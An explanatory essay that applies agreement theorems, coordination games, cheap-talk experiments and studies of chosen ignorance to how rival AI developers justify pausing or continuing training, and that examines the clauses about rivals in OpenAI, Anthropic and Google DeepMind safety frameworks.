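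Sharing evidence can change the conclusions of people who already agree. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private. Whatever number each of them sees, the chance that the two numbers match is one in six, and this is common knowledge. Announcing their probabilities therefore changes nothing, but if Alice said that she had rolled a six, Bob would know whether the numbers matched. Two AI developers could be in the same position if a run were dangerous because of a combination of faults and each developer had found only one of them. Both might openly continue, in full agreement, when their combined results would have proved that the run was dangerous.

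Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare when people announce exact probabilities. The review illustrates this with slightly unfair dice, whose faces each have a 16.4% to 17% chance of coming up. With these dice, Alice's probability of a match depends on her roll, so announcing it reveals her number. A yes-or-no decision reveals far less. With a threshold of 40%, Alice would "continue" whatever she rolled, so Bob would learn nothing from her decision. Announcing that a run will go ahead is therefore a poor substitute for publishing the risk estimate behind it, and the estimate is a poor substitute for the test results.

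Sharing probabilities can also inform people who already agree. In another of the review's examples, two people each see one toss of a coin and think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When one announces this estimate, the other moves to about 94%, because they may have seen different tosses. Similarly, two developers that each put the chance of danger just below their threshold for pausing could both decide to pause after comparing figures.

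The process can take a long time. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that it ends after finitely many rounds if there are finitely many states to distinguish. But for any number of rounds, they can construct a case in which both sides repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last one. Two developers could thus announce opposite decisions for months and still be on their way to agreement. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) treats a dialogue as over only when neither side will later change its mind. A journalist who hears the same two answers every month cannot easily tell whether that point will ever come.

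### What the argument assumes

The developers in the example have the same prior and the same threshold, and they reason perfectly. Each of these assumptions has critics, and Aumann was among the first.

**Common priors.** Aumann took the common prior assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that people should differ in their probabilities only if they have different information. Aumann conceded that his theorem might count as evidence against this, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree about probabilities. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. The psychologist Amos Tversky also suggested to him that people may disregard information they find unpleasant.

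The two developers can continue to make different decisions if their priors differ. Suppose B thinks state 3 is twice as likely as any other state, while A still considers all nine equally likely, and each knows this about the other. The announcements begin as before, and B again rules out state 4. But B now puts the chance of danger at 2/4 rather than 1/3, so it keeps pausing while A continues. Neither can learn anything more from the other's decision. This objection seems especially strong for frontier AI, where developers have little experience of serious accidents that could make their priors more similar.

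Announcements usually create common *p*-belief rather than full common knowledge. Monderer and Samet showed in 1989 that if people share a common prior and their posteriors are common *p*-belief, those posteriors must be close together, and the maximum gap shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 1. But even a small gap can lead to different decisions. If two developers estimate 39% and 41% and the threshold is 40%, one continues and the other pauses.

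**Information in partitions.** Modeling information as a partition assumes that people notice everything they can infer from their situation, including from what they have not heard. Geanakoplos gives reasons to doubt this in *Game Theory Without Partitions*. People often take a signal at face value. A worker told to produce 100 widgets could infer something about the boss's mood or the health of the industry, but usually just makes the widgets. People also often fail to notice when nothing happens.

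In the nine-state example, B changes its mind because A sticks to its plan. If B treats A's second announcement as mere repetition, it never rules out state 4 and continues to pause while A trains. Real companies could easily make this mistake, because a rival's unchanged plans rarely attract much attention.

Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, found that his version of the result requires only that whatever people know is true and that they know that they know it. They don't have to know when they don't know something. The inattentive B does not contradict this, because B has not taken in what A's second announcement implies, so the divergence is public but not common knowledge between them. An outsider who has read both announcements could still mistake it for common knowledge.

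The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in 1954 with a story about a businessman considering buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and also if he knew that the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing who will win. Any rule that sets a threshold for the probability of danger, such as 40%, obeys the principle, because an average of numbers below the threshold is also below it.

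Other sensible rules may not. Suppose a new model certainly has one of two faults, X or Y, and a developer can repair either if it knows which one the model has. The developer would continue if it knew the fault was X, and also if it knew the fault was Y, but it would pause if it knew only that the model had one of them. Now suppose that A's tests always identify the fault and B's never do. Then A will always continue and B will always pause, and both facts can be common knowledge. The two developers follow the same rule, and private information fully explains why they act differently.

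A defender of the principle can reply that "continue" covers two different actions, repairing X and repairing Y. B does not know which repair A is making, so A's full action is not common knowledge. This reply seems right, but it limits what outsiders can infer from an announcement, because a company that says it is pausing or continuing leaves out most of what it is doing.

**Like-minded decision rules.** The extension to decisions requires both developers to do the same thing when they have the same information. Samet (2022) stresses that they must share the same interests, as two doctors treating the same patient might. Otherwise one doctor's decision gives the other no reason to copy it. Two AI companies competing for customers share far fewer interests than the doctors do.

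In 1990 Moses and Nachum raised a different objection to Cave and Bacharach's proof, about its logic. The proof depends on what A would do if it knew only *S*, but in a partition A is never in that position. In the nine-state example, A always knows which of its three groups contains the true state, so it never knows merely that the state is between 1 and 6. A is also never simply less informed in one state than in another. If A knows a fact in one state but not in a second, then in the second it knows that it does not know the fact, which it could not know in the first. The sure-thing principle compares a better-informed decision-maker with a worse-informed one, but A's knowledge in two states of a partition never differs in that way.

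Samet replied in 2010 by comparing two people instead. Under his principle, if Bob knows that Alice knows at least as much as he does, and knows what she has decided, he should make the same decision. In his example, the two are detectives from the same police academy. They gather evidence together until Bob goes home at five, and Alice continues into the night. If Bob learns whom she has decided to arrest, he should agree, because he would have reached the same decision with her evidence.

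This does not yet cover two developers that each know something the other doesn't. Samet therefore adds a third detective, who gets all his information from television, so that everyone always knows at least as much as he does, and assumes that this detective can also make a decision that obeys the principle. Suppose he knows exactly what is common knowledge, including Alice's and Bob's decisions. He knows what Alice decided and that she is at least as well informed as he is, so he must decide as she does. For the same reason he must decide as Bob does, so Alice and Bob must have made the same decision.

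Other theorists have made their own repairs. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, accept that Moses and Nachum found a flaw and restate the principle to avoid it. *Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results* adds to the model what people would believe in situations that do not arise. In his later paper, Samet shows that the comparison between Alice and Bob is too weak to produce agreement, and he identifies a stronger form of the sure-thing principle that is equivalent to agreement. The equivalence clarifies the theorem but will not persuade a sceptic, who can reject the stronger principle for the same reasons they reject the conclusion.

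Moses and Nachum's objection does little to weaken the example of the two developers. Both use a threshold for the probability of danger, and that probability across *S* is well defined even if no one could ever know only *S*. The objection matters more for decisions that are not based on a probability, such as when a company works through a checklist of safety conditions. Competing AI developers may also want different things, which is a more serious problem for them.

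### When payoffs depend on the rival

Unlike the developers in the nine-state example, real developers care what their rivals do, because a developer that pauses may lose its place in the market. This undermines the exchange of announcements, since A may have a reason to lie. After B announces its pause in state 1, A could falsely announce that it will pause too. B would conclude that the state was 4 and that danger was certain, and would stay paused while A kept training. Aumann noted that when two people tell each other their posteriors, the posteriors become common knowledge only if the two trust each other.

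Geanakoplos proves a version of the result for games in which payoffs depend on what others do. In an equilibrium of such a game, each player's plan is the best response to the others' plans given what that player knows. Suppose it is common knowledge in equilibrium that A pauses and B continues. B then continues in every state in *S*, so A faces the same behaviour from B in all of them. Pausing is A's best response in every one of its groups in *S*, so it would also be A's best response if A knew only *S*. The same reasoning applies to B and continuing, so the two actions would still be an equilibrium if both developers had only the shared information *S*.

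As before, we can explain what the developers do without private information. But Geanakoplos does not prove that they do the same thing. He also does not show that they will reach an equilibrium, or which one they will reach if there are several.

Even two identical developers can have good reason to act differently. The table below shows a case where a race is so dangerous that a developer would rather fall behind than join one. A's payoff is listed first.

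| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 9, 9 | 6, 10 |
| **A continues** | 10, 6 | 5, 5 |

If B pauses, A does better by continuing (10 rather than 9). If B continues, A does better by pausing (6 rather than 5). If neither developer randomises, the stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one pauses and the other continues. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. One developer can train while the other waits even if both have the same evidence, priors and preferences, and know all this about each other. Which one waits may depend only on who announced a training run first.

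In the assurance game described at the beginning, by contrast, a developer that pauses alone gets 0 and could get 7 by continuing, so it has no reason to stay paused if it is certain that its rival is continuing. If the developers keep acting differently and this is common knowledge, that is evidence that at least one of them is not playing that game or is not choosing its best response. When both developers act alike, the theorem does not determine whether they will both pause or both continue, and their shared information may be the same in either case.

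### What a public divergence can still show

All of this applies only to actions that are common knowledge. Releases often are, but training runs usually are not. If A pauses publicly while B trains in secret, their different choices may be due entirely to what each found in its own tests.

If two developers' actions are common knowledge and the difference between them lasts, a developer cannot fully explain it by saying it has seen different evidence. Its rival has had the chance to take that evidence into account, at least as far as the developer's decisions reveal it. The two must differ in something besides information, unless one has misread the other or words like "pause" and "continue" hide important details.

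A and B may have different aims. Suppose both put the chance of danger at 1/3 after their exchange, but A's threshold for pausing is 40% and B's is 30%. B will pause and A will continue, though neither is mistaken about the risk. B may care more than A about avoiding an accident, or less about being first.

Two companies may have different priors. One whose leaders have long expected advanced AI to be dangerous may read a worrying test result as confirmation, while the other attributes it to a fault in the test. They could exchange every result they have and still disagree, as A and B do when B thinks state 3 is twice as likely as the others.

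The two developers may also be in different competitive positions. Suppose that, in the assurance game, A has a comfortable lead and would get 7.5 instead of 0 if it paused alone. A should pause whatever B does, since it gets 9 rather than 8 if B pauses and 7.5 rather than 7 if B continues. Suppose also that B is behind and would get 10 instead of 8 by continuing alone. B should continue whatever A does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. So even if the developers agree completely about the danger, A should pause and B should continue.

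A person's position can affect what they do even when their evidence and prior stay the same. For example, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's is 14 days. If competitive pressure explains the difference, the shorter wait does not mean that he thinks the models are less dangerous when Anthropic acts alone.

Even when everyone knows that two companies made different decisions, the decisions alone cannot show why. Outsiders could narrow down the explanation if developers published their risk estimates and the thresholds at which they would pause. Equal estimates with different thresholds would point to differences in aims or competitive position. If the estimates still differed after both companies had seen all the same test results, that would point to different priors or a mistake by one of them.

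## Informational excuses for acting differently

An informational excuse is a party's claim that it acted differently from others because it did not know something, could not check it, or could not count on the others knowing it. For example, a developer that keeps training while a rival pauses may say that it had not heard about the pause or could not confirm it. The excuse implies that better information would have changed the party's decision, so one way to test it is to supply the information and see whether the party's behavior changes.

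### What removes each excuse

Suppose developer A has paused and developer B is still training. Both have the payoffs of the assurance game, where a developer should pause only if it is at least 7/8 sure that its rival will pause.

"We did not know" means B had not heard about A's pause. An announcement removes this excuse once it reaches B. For example, in the five weeks between Anthropic's stock market filing and Amodei's essay, a rival might not have known about the delay to pretraining, but it could have found out by reading a public document.

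B may also know that A paused without knowing why. If A stopped because its tests revealed a danger that B's tests did not, A would have to publish the finding as well as the decision to pause.

"We could not check" means that B heard about the pause but did not believe in it enough to act. Verification will help, even if it is imperfect, but repeating the announcement will not. Suppose A's announcement leaves B only 50% sure of the pause, and an inspector always recognises a real pause and catches a false one six times in seven. If A passes the inspection, B's confidence rises to 7/8. B can still say that it isn't certain, but in this game that is no longer a reason to continue.

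The excuse "We could not count on the others knowing" applies only when there is a third developer, C. Suppose B has heard about A's pause and believes it is real, but would pause only alongside C. B cannot tell whether C has heard. If the inspector reports to B in confidence, B can no longer say that it could not check, but it still does not know what C knows. An announcement removes this excuse if all three developers see one another receive it. The inspector's finding has to be public too, because C may not believe A's claim alone, and then B could not count on C to pause.

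METR, a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and made its results public in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A rival can no longer excuse acting differently by saying that it did not know METR's conclusions, but it can fairly say that it could not check how METR reached them. It can still take into account that METR saw the data and had no obvious reason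 to flatter Anthropic.

### Excuses that information cannot remove

Even full disclosure may not remove the excuse "We disagree about the risk." Sharing test results may end the disagreement if it comes from different evidence, but parties with different priors may still disagree after seeing the same results.

"We would lose too much" is ambiguous. B may mean that it would lose too much by pausing alone. Proof that its rivals had stopped would then reassure it, so the problem is partly one of information. Or B may mean that it would lose too much by giving up the chance to get ahead while its rivals are stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and proof that they had stopped would only confirm that B had that chance. To tell which B means, a listener can ask whether it would pause if its rivals had verifiably stopped.

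A company may also say, "We did not think the others would follow." In an assurance game, this can be a good reason to continue even if everyone would prefer a joint pause. Evidence about what another company did last week does not settle what it will do next week. A binding agreement or a record of kept promises could help, but more facts about that company's present conduct might not.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

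Two chief executives came close to making informational excuses in public at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both in *Racing to Ruin* before setting out a model of a dangerous technology race. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would call for a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join it. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, saying, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." But he said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

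Hassabis's answer is closest to "we did not know", because it depends on his knowing what every competitor will do. If every competitor promised to pause tomorrow, his excuse would probably become "we could not check", because he still would not know whether they would keep their promises. His answer also commits him to less than it may seem to, since someone can advocate a pause for everyone and still be tempted to continue when the pause comes.

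Amodei's excuse is partly "we could not check", because enforcing an agreement requires detecting violations. But enforcement also involves penalties, which change the payoffs. If every company wanted to pause whenever the others did, and expected them to keep to it, reliable checking would be enough. Amodei's wish for enforcement makes most sense if he thinks at least one other company would break the agreement, even after seeing the others keep it, because it would lose too much by complying.

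Each man made his preference public, and neither suggested that the others might not know it. Both companies went on developing new models, but that doesn't show that either man was insincere, because the question was about every competitor, not just their two companies. Amodei later objected to a general pause on the grounds that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, and evidence that his American rivals had stopped would not answer that objection.

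### Telling a reason from a pretext

When a company says that it did not know something, its ignorance explains what it did only if it would have acted differently had it known. Even then, if it could easily have found out, it chose to remain ignorant and owes an explanation for that choice too.

Suppose A publishes a short, reliable report on whether it has paused, and B declines to read it. B thinks there is a 50% chance that A has paused, and A will not change course whatever B does. If B continues without reading the report, it can expect 7.5 points. If B reads it, B can pause when A has paused and get 9, or continue when A has not and get 7, for an average of 8. Reading the report therefore raises B's expected score by half a point.

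More generally, let *p* be the chance that A has paused. If *p* is below the 7/8 threshold and B doesn't read the report, B continues and expects 7 + *p*. If B reads it, B expects 9*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + 2*p*. The report is therefore worth *p* to B. An analyst could read it in an afternoon, at a tiny fraction of the cost of a training run, so a B with these payoffs should almost always want to read it.

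In the prisoner's dilemma, B continues whether or not the report shows that A has paused, so B gains nothing by reading it. B's refusal to read it is therefore evidence that B would have continued anyway. If B later says, "We did not know that A had paused," that is probably a pretext.

B could have other reasons for not reading the report, though. If it thinks the chance of a pause is 1%, the report is worth only a hundredth of a point, and B may in good faith not bother. This explanation is much less plausible once the pause has been widely reported. B's lawyers may also worry that reading a competitor's technical documents will lead to accusations of copying or collusion. B could then ask an outside firm to read the report and tell it only whether A has paused. If B refuses that too, the lawyers' worry is probably not the real reason.

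Ignorance can also be an advantage. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1950s that threats cannot sway a bargainer who cannot receive messages. In the game of chicken, where one developer gives way and the other continues, B may gain by making sure A knows that B is not listening. A then cannot make B give way by announcing that it will continue. If A expects B to continue regardless, A's best response is to pause, which leaves B with the lead.

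Finally, B may avoid reading the report because it would have to act on it. If B knew that A had paused, its employees, its regulator or its own published policy might force it to pause too, even though its managers would rather continue. In this case, B really would have acted differently had it read the report.

Outsiders cannot see what B would have done, but they can learn something from its other behaviour. A company that follows its rivals' product launches closely cannot easily claim that it has no time for their safety reports. B could also state in advance what evidence would lead it to pause training. If that evidence arrived and B kept training, it would have to admit that it had another reason for continuing.

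### Experiments on chosen ignorance

Psychologists and economists have found that people often avoid information that would make selfishness uncomfortable. In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked participants to choose between two ways of paying themselves and another person, who could not influence the choice.

| | Chooser receives | Other person receives (version 1) | Other person receives (version 2) |
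|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **Option B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the comparison group, everyone knew they were playing version 1, and 14 of 19 choosers (74%) gave up a dollar to pick the fair option, B. In another group, choosers saw their own payments but not the other person's. They knew the two versions were equally likely and could click a button, at no cost, to find out which applied. About 44% chose not to click. Of the 16 choosers who were playing version 1, only 6 picked the fair option.

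The money at stake was the same in both groups, and everyone in the second group could have learned what the first group knew. Having the option not to know was enough to make most choosers act selfishly. Some of them must have been people who would have chosen B if the experimenters had told them the payments.

That experiment was small, but later studies support its main finding. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), Linh Vu and colleagues combined 56 comparisons from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40% of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Participants were 15.6 percentage points less likely to act altruistically when they could avoid the information than when the experimenters gave it to them.

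These two averages give a rough idea of how many avoiders were using a pretext. If everyone who avoided the information then acted selfishly, and everyone who looked acted as they would have if someone had told them, then about 16 of every 40 avoiders would have acted altruistically if told. The other 24 would have been selfish anyway, so ignorance doesn't explain their choice. Ignorance did affect what the 16 chose, but they could have got the information with a click.

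These results do not apply directly to AI companies. The participants were individuals deciding about a few dollars, and the people they affected could not respond, whereas a rival developer can. Learning about a rival's plans is also commercially useful, which should make companies more curious than the participants were. However, a company has much more to lose if what it learns obliges it to act, and its lawyers can advise it on what not to write down.

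Companies' motives for avoiding information may also differ from those of individuals. Vu and colleagues found evidence that people avoid information partly to keep a good opinion of themselves. A company's managers may have the same motive, but they also have to think about courts, investors and their own staff. And one department may know something that another doesn't, as when a safety team reads a rival's report but never sends it to the executives who decide on the next training run.

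Companies sometimes choose ignorance. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB, then asked an American lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without telling him about the copying. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated this as equivalent to knowledge. Under the court's test, a company is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer that merely leaves a report unopened might not meet this test, but one that orders its staff not to tell the executives about its contents probably would.

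The evidence is good reason to question "we did not know" when the information was free. It does not show how often AI companies avoid information, so the 40% figure cannot be assumed to hold for them.

### Clauses about rivals in company frameworks

Some developers' safety policies include clauses about rivals' behaviour. These policies are voluntary documents in which a company describes the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it plans to use. A clause about rivals can serve as an informational excuse prepared in advance, so it matters what evidence the company needs before using the clause, who judges that evidence, and whether the public finds out.

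Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

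OpenAI judges all of this itself. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's risk decisions in general. Under it, the advisory group may review those decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. Two companies could take turns relaxing their safeguards, each citing the other. The requirement to stay more protective should prevent this, because a company could not cite a competitor with stronger safeguards as its excuse. But that depends on a shared way to compare safeguards. If each company sincerely considers its own safeguards stronger, both can keep weakening them. The clause may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting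 the framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

**Anthropic.** Under the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, reversed the role of evidence about rivals, which Anthropic now needs before it is bound to delay. Anthropic also no longer promises to meet its full industry-wide recommendations alone.

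Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, describes two situations in which the company must delay development and deployment if necessary. Both concern "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
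- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, as far as it can tell.

A weaker commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but does not have to delay anything.

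Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgment. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy and, with the chief executive, approves the company's Risk Reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint directors, must also approve a report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers impose anyway. If Anthropic uses that argument when it considers the industry's overall risk high, the report must also cover what Anthropic knows about competitors and how this affected its assessment.

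The public can read these reports, with redactions, every three to six months. But Anthropic does not have to announce that it looked for evidence about its rivals and found too little for a commitment to apply. It can therefore continue because it could not check, without anyone outside the company knowing why.

The commitments may now have practical effect. In a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the research-automation threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Five days before that filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July. If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, whether it has to delay depends largely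 on what it can establish about its competitors.

This creates a temptation like the one in the experiments, because only strong evidence about rivals can bind Anthropic. The old policy had a similar problem with evidence about the company's own models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that reaching a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. Version 3 reduces that incentive but creates one to avoid learning how careful competitors are.

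Anthropic has some protection against this temptation. At least 200 employees see its unredacted Risk Reports and can raise concerns, and the company remains free to pause in any circumstances. Its reason for the change also deserves weight, since if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development. But this justifies continuing only when rivals are in fact careless, so the company should want to find out whether they are.

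Under a 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's adoption of the protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The framework did not specify what evidence was needed or who would judge it, and it did not require an announcement. The company has since revised the framework, most recently as version 3.1 (2026). The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. If the company relaxed its safeguards because of a rival, outsiders would have little means of checking its reasons.

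The difference between OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's matters most when a company knows little about its rivals. In that case, OpenAI must keep its safeguards as they are, because it has not confirmed anything that would let it relax them, while Anthropic is not bound to delay. Anthropic's second commitment applies only if it has strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model, so a single secretive one can keep the commitment from applying even if all the others have excellent safeguards. The careful competitors can remove part of that excuse by publishing safety arguments that Anthropic can check.

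## Announcements, disclosure and proof

A developer can tell its rivals about a pause in three ways. It can announce an intention, such as "We will not start our next training run before January." It can disclose a fact, such as "We have not started the run." Or it can disclose the fact with evidence, for instance by letting an outside inspector confirm what its processors have been doing. Evidence can establish what a developer has done but cannot prove an intention, because the developer may change its mind.

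Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Both "we will pause" and "we have paused" are cheap talk when the speaker offers no evidence and risks nothing by lying.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It makes sense to ask a company for evidence of the claim "We started no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP in December", whereas "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague to be false. The definition does not require certainty, which suits the assurance game, where a developer needs to be only 7/8 sure that its rival will pause.

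Brundage and colleagues want such claims to let a developer verify, among other things, that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners. Their ten recommendations include work on outside audits, records of how a company built a system, and detailed measurement of the computing power used in a single project. They add that checking claims would not be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and developers also need the right incentives.

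### Whether "we will pause" tells a rival anything

In 1990 Aumann argued that an announcement may carry no information even in an assurance game, where both sides would like to cooperate. His example has the same payoffs as the two developers' table. A gains if B pauses, whether A pauses too (9 rather than 0) or continues (8 rather than 7). A therefore has a reason to say "we will pause" to encourage B to pause, whatever A intends to do. B can work this out, so the announcement should not change how likely B thinks A is to pause.

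*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) separates two properties that make a message believable. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together and one tells the other which restaurant she is going to, her message has both properties. "We will pause" is self-committing, because a developer that expects its rival to pause gets 9 by pausing and 8 by continuing. It is not self-signalling, because a developer that means to continue also wants its rival to believe that it will pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, "We will pause" has neither property.

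Joseph Farrell replied to Aumann's argument in 1988, before the 1990 paper appeared. He accepted it for a player who decides what to do before choosing what to say, but thought the case much less clear for a player who speaks first and decides afterwards. If A announces a pause and then thinks it at least 7/8 likely that B will respond by pausing, A's best choice is to pause as well, so the announcement can be self-fulfilling. But if A expects B to ignore the announcement, A should continue, and B is right to ignore it. Both patterns of belief are consistent, so theory alone does not determine which will occur.

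The temptation to lie is also small in this game, because a developer that continues gains only 1 point by misleading its rival. If it stood to lose more than that for a false announcement, through a fine or a damaged reputation, it would do better to say nothing, and B could then believe any announcement. If only a quarter of lies were discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points. False statements of fact are easier to penalize than broken intentions, because a developer that resumes training can always claim that it changed its mind.

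### What talk achieves in experiments

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's argument on students in Barcelona. In one version, the payoffs were ten times those in the developers' table. One member of each pair wrote down what they intended to do, and then both chose. Senders announced cooperation 89 times out of 90, and both players cooperated 77 times (86%). Without messages, both cooperated 17% of the time.

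Nearly every sender announced cooperation, so the message could not have helped receivers tell cooperative senders from the rest. It seems instead to have changed what both players expected, and so what they did, as Farrell's reply would suggest.

Charness also had some senders choose their move before writing their message, in a slightly less risky version of the game where a player who cooperated alone got 10 instead of 0. Both players cooperated 38% of the time, compared with 88% when the message came first and 13% when there was no message. Results varied widely among the six groups, with two cooperating almost always and two almost never. The order of speaking and deciding seems to matter, even though it gives the players no new reason to lie or tell the truth. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders announced cooperation 71 times out of 90 but kept their word only 7 times, so the students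 in the assurance games were not simply honouring what they had written.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found results much closer to Aumann's prediction. In their Manchester experiment, both players sent a message by computer before choosing. In a game to which Aumann's argument applies, both cooperated 18.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% without messages. Even when both had announced cooperation, fewer than half of their choices were cooperative. In another game, a player who did not cooperate got the same payoff whatever the partner did, so had nothing to gain by misleading the partner. Messages raised joint cooperation in that game from 2% to 70%.

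When Charness repeated the less successful of these games with one sender instead of two, both players cooperated 84% of the time, so the payoffs cannot explain why his results were so different. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that handwritten messages may be more believable, or that participants in the two cities may have expected different things of one another.

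A more recent experiment supports the first of these explanations. In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) found that pairs reached the better outcome 20% of the time without messages, 90% when one player could send a message, and 51% when both could. Players tended to cooperate only if every message proposed cooperating, and when both could send messages, both proposed it in only 62% of pairs. If AI developers behave similarly, one company announcing a pause first may achieve more than several making statements at the same time.

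In another version, only one of the two players gained from the better outcome. Pairs then reached it 2% of the time without messages, and 27% or 28% with them. The main problem was that people proposed it less often. When only one player could send a message, fewer than half of the senders proposed it, compared with 92% when both players stood to gain. A developer with little to gain from a joint pause may likewise not suggest one. Agranov's survey of such experiments in *Communication in Games* also finds that talk tends to help pairs more than larger groups, though this compares separate studies.

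Past behaviour can help as well as words. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) let some participants receive a message from their partner and showed others what the partner had done in the previous round with someone else. In an assurance game where nobody gained by lying, partners made matching choices 51% of the time with neither kind of information, 67% when one could see the other's last action, and 84% with a message. In a prisoner's dilemma, where players have no reason in theory to believe a promise to cooperate, messages and past actions each raised cooperation from 22% to 40%. *Words, Deeds and Lies*, also by Duffy and Feltovich, found that combining the two led to better outcomes when they agreed and worse ones when they conflicted. A developer that has kept to its earlier pauses should therefore find it easier to persuade its rivals than one that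 has not.

Some experiments have tested ways to make what players say more credible. In *Coordination with Communication under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2018), coordination rose by nearly 50% when players were asked to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth. *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment* (Avoyan and Ramos, 2023) studied a game in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort any player makes. Players did better when they could gradually bind themselves to what they said than when they could only talk. Developers might copy this by making binding commitments to pause for one week at a time, as each sees the others do the same.

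Announcing a pause can worry investors, so real announcements are seldom free. In *Pre-play communication with forgone costly messages*, Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) found that even a small charge for sending messages made people send far fewer, but they could still coordinate about as often as when messages were free.

These results give rivals some reason to take an unverified announcement seriously if they believe the developers are in an assurance game. But the players were risking only a few dollars. Most of Charness's senders kept their word in the assurance games when they wrote their message before choosing a move, but most of those in the prisoner's dilemma broke it. A rival that does not know which game a developer is playing therefore cannot rely on the developer's word alone.

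### Why silence can be bad news

Evidence changes what an audience can infer from a company's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that companies may reveal almost everything voluntarily if they can prove what they say. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose the safety quality of each firm in an industry is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each firm knows its own number and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent, but it cannot prove a false number. Customers value a silent firm at the average quality of all silent firms, and every firm wants customers to value it as highly as possible.

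1. If every firm is silent, customers value each at 0.5. Any firm above 0.5 does better by disclosing.
2. The firms that are still silent now lie between 0 and 0.5, so customers value them at 0.25. Any firm above 0.25 does better by disclosing.
3. The average for silent firms falls to 0.125, and firms above that level disclose.

The process continues until only a firm with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. This is because whenever the silent firms differ in quality, the best of them is better than their average, so it gains by disclosing.

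The same reasoning applies to a pause. Developers that have stopped training will prove it if they can do so easily and want their rivals to know. Rivals can then infer that a silent developer is still training, even if no law requires disclosure.

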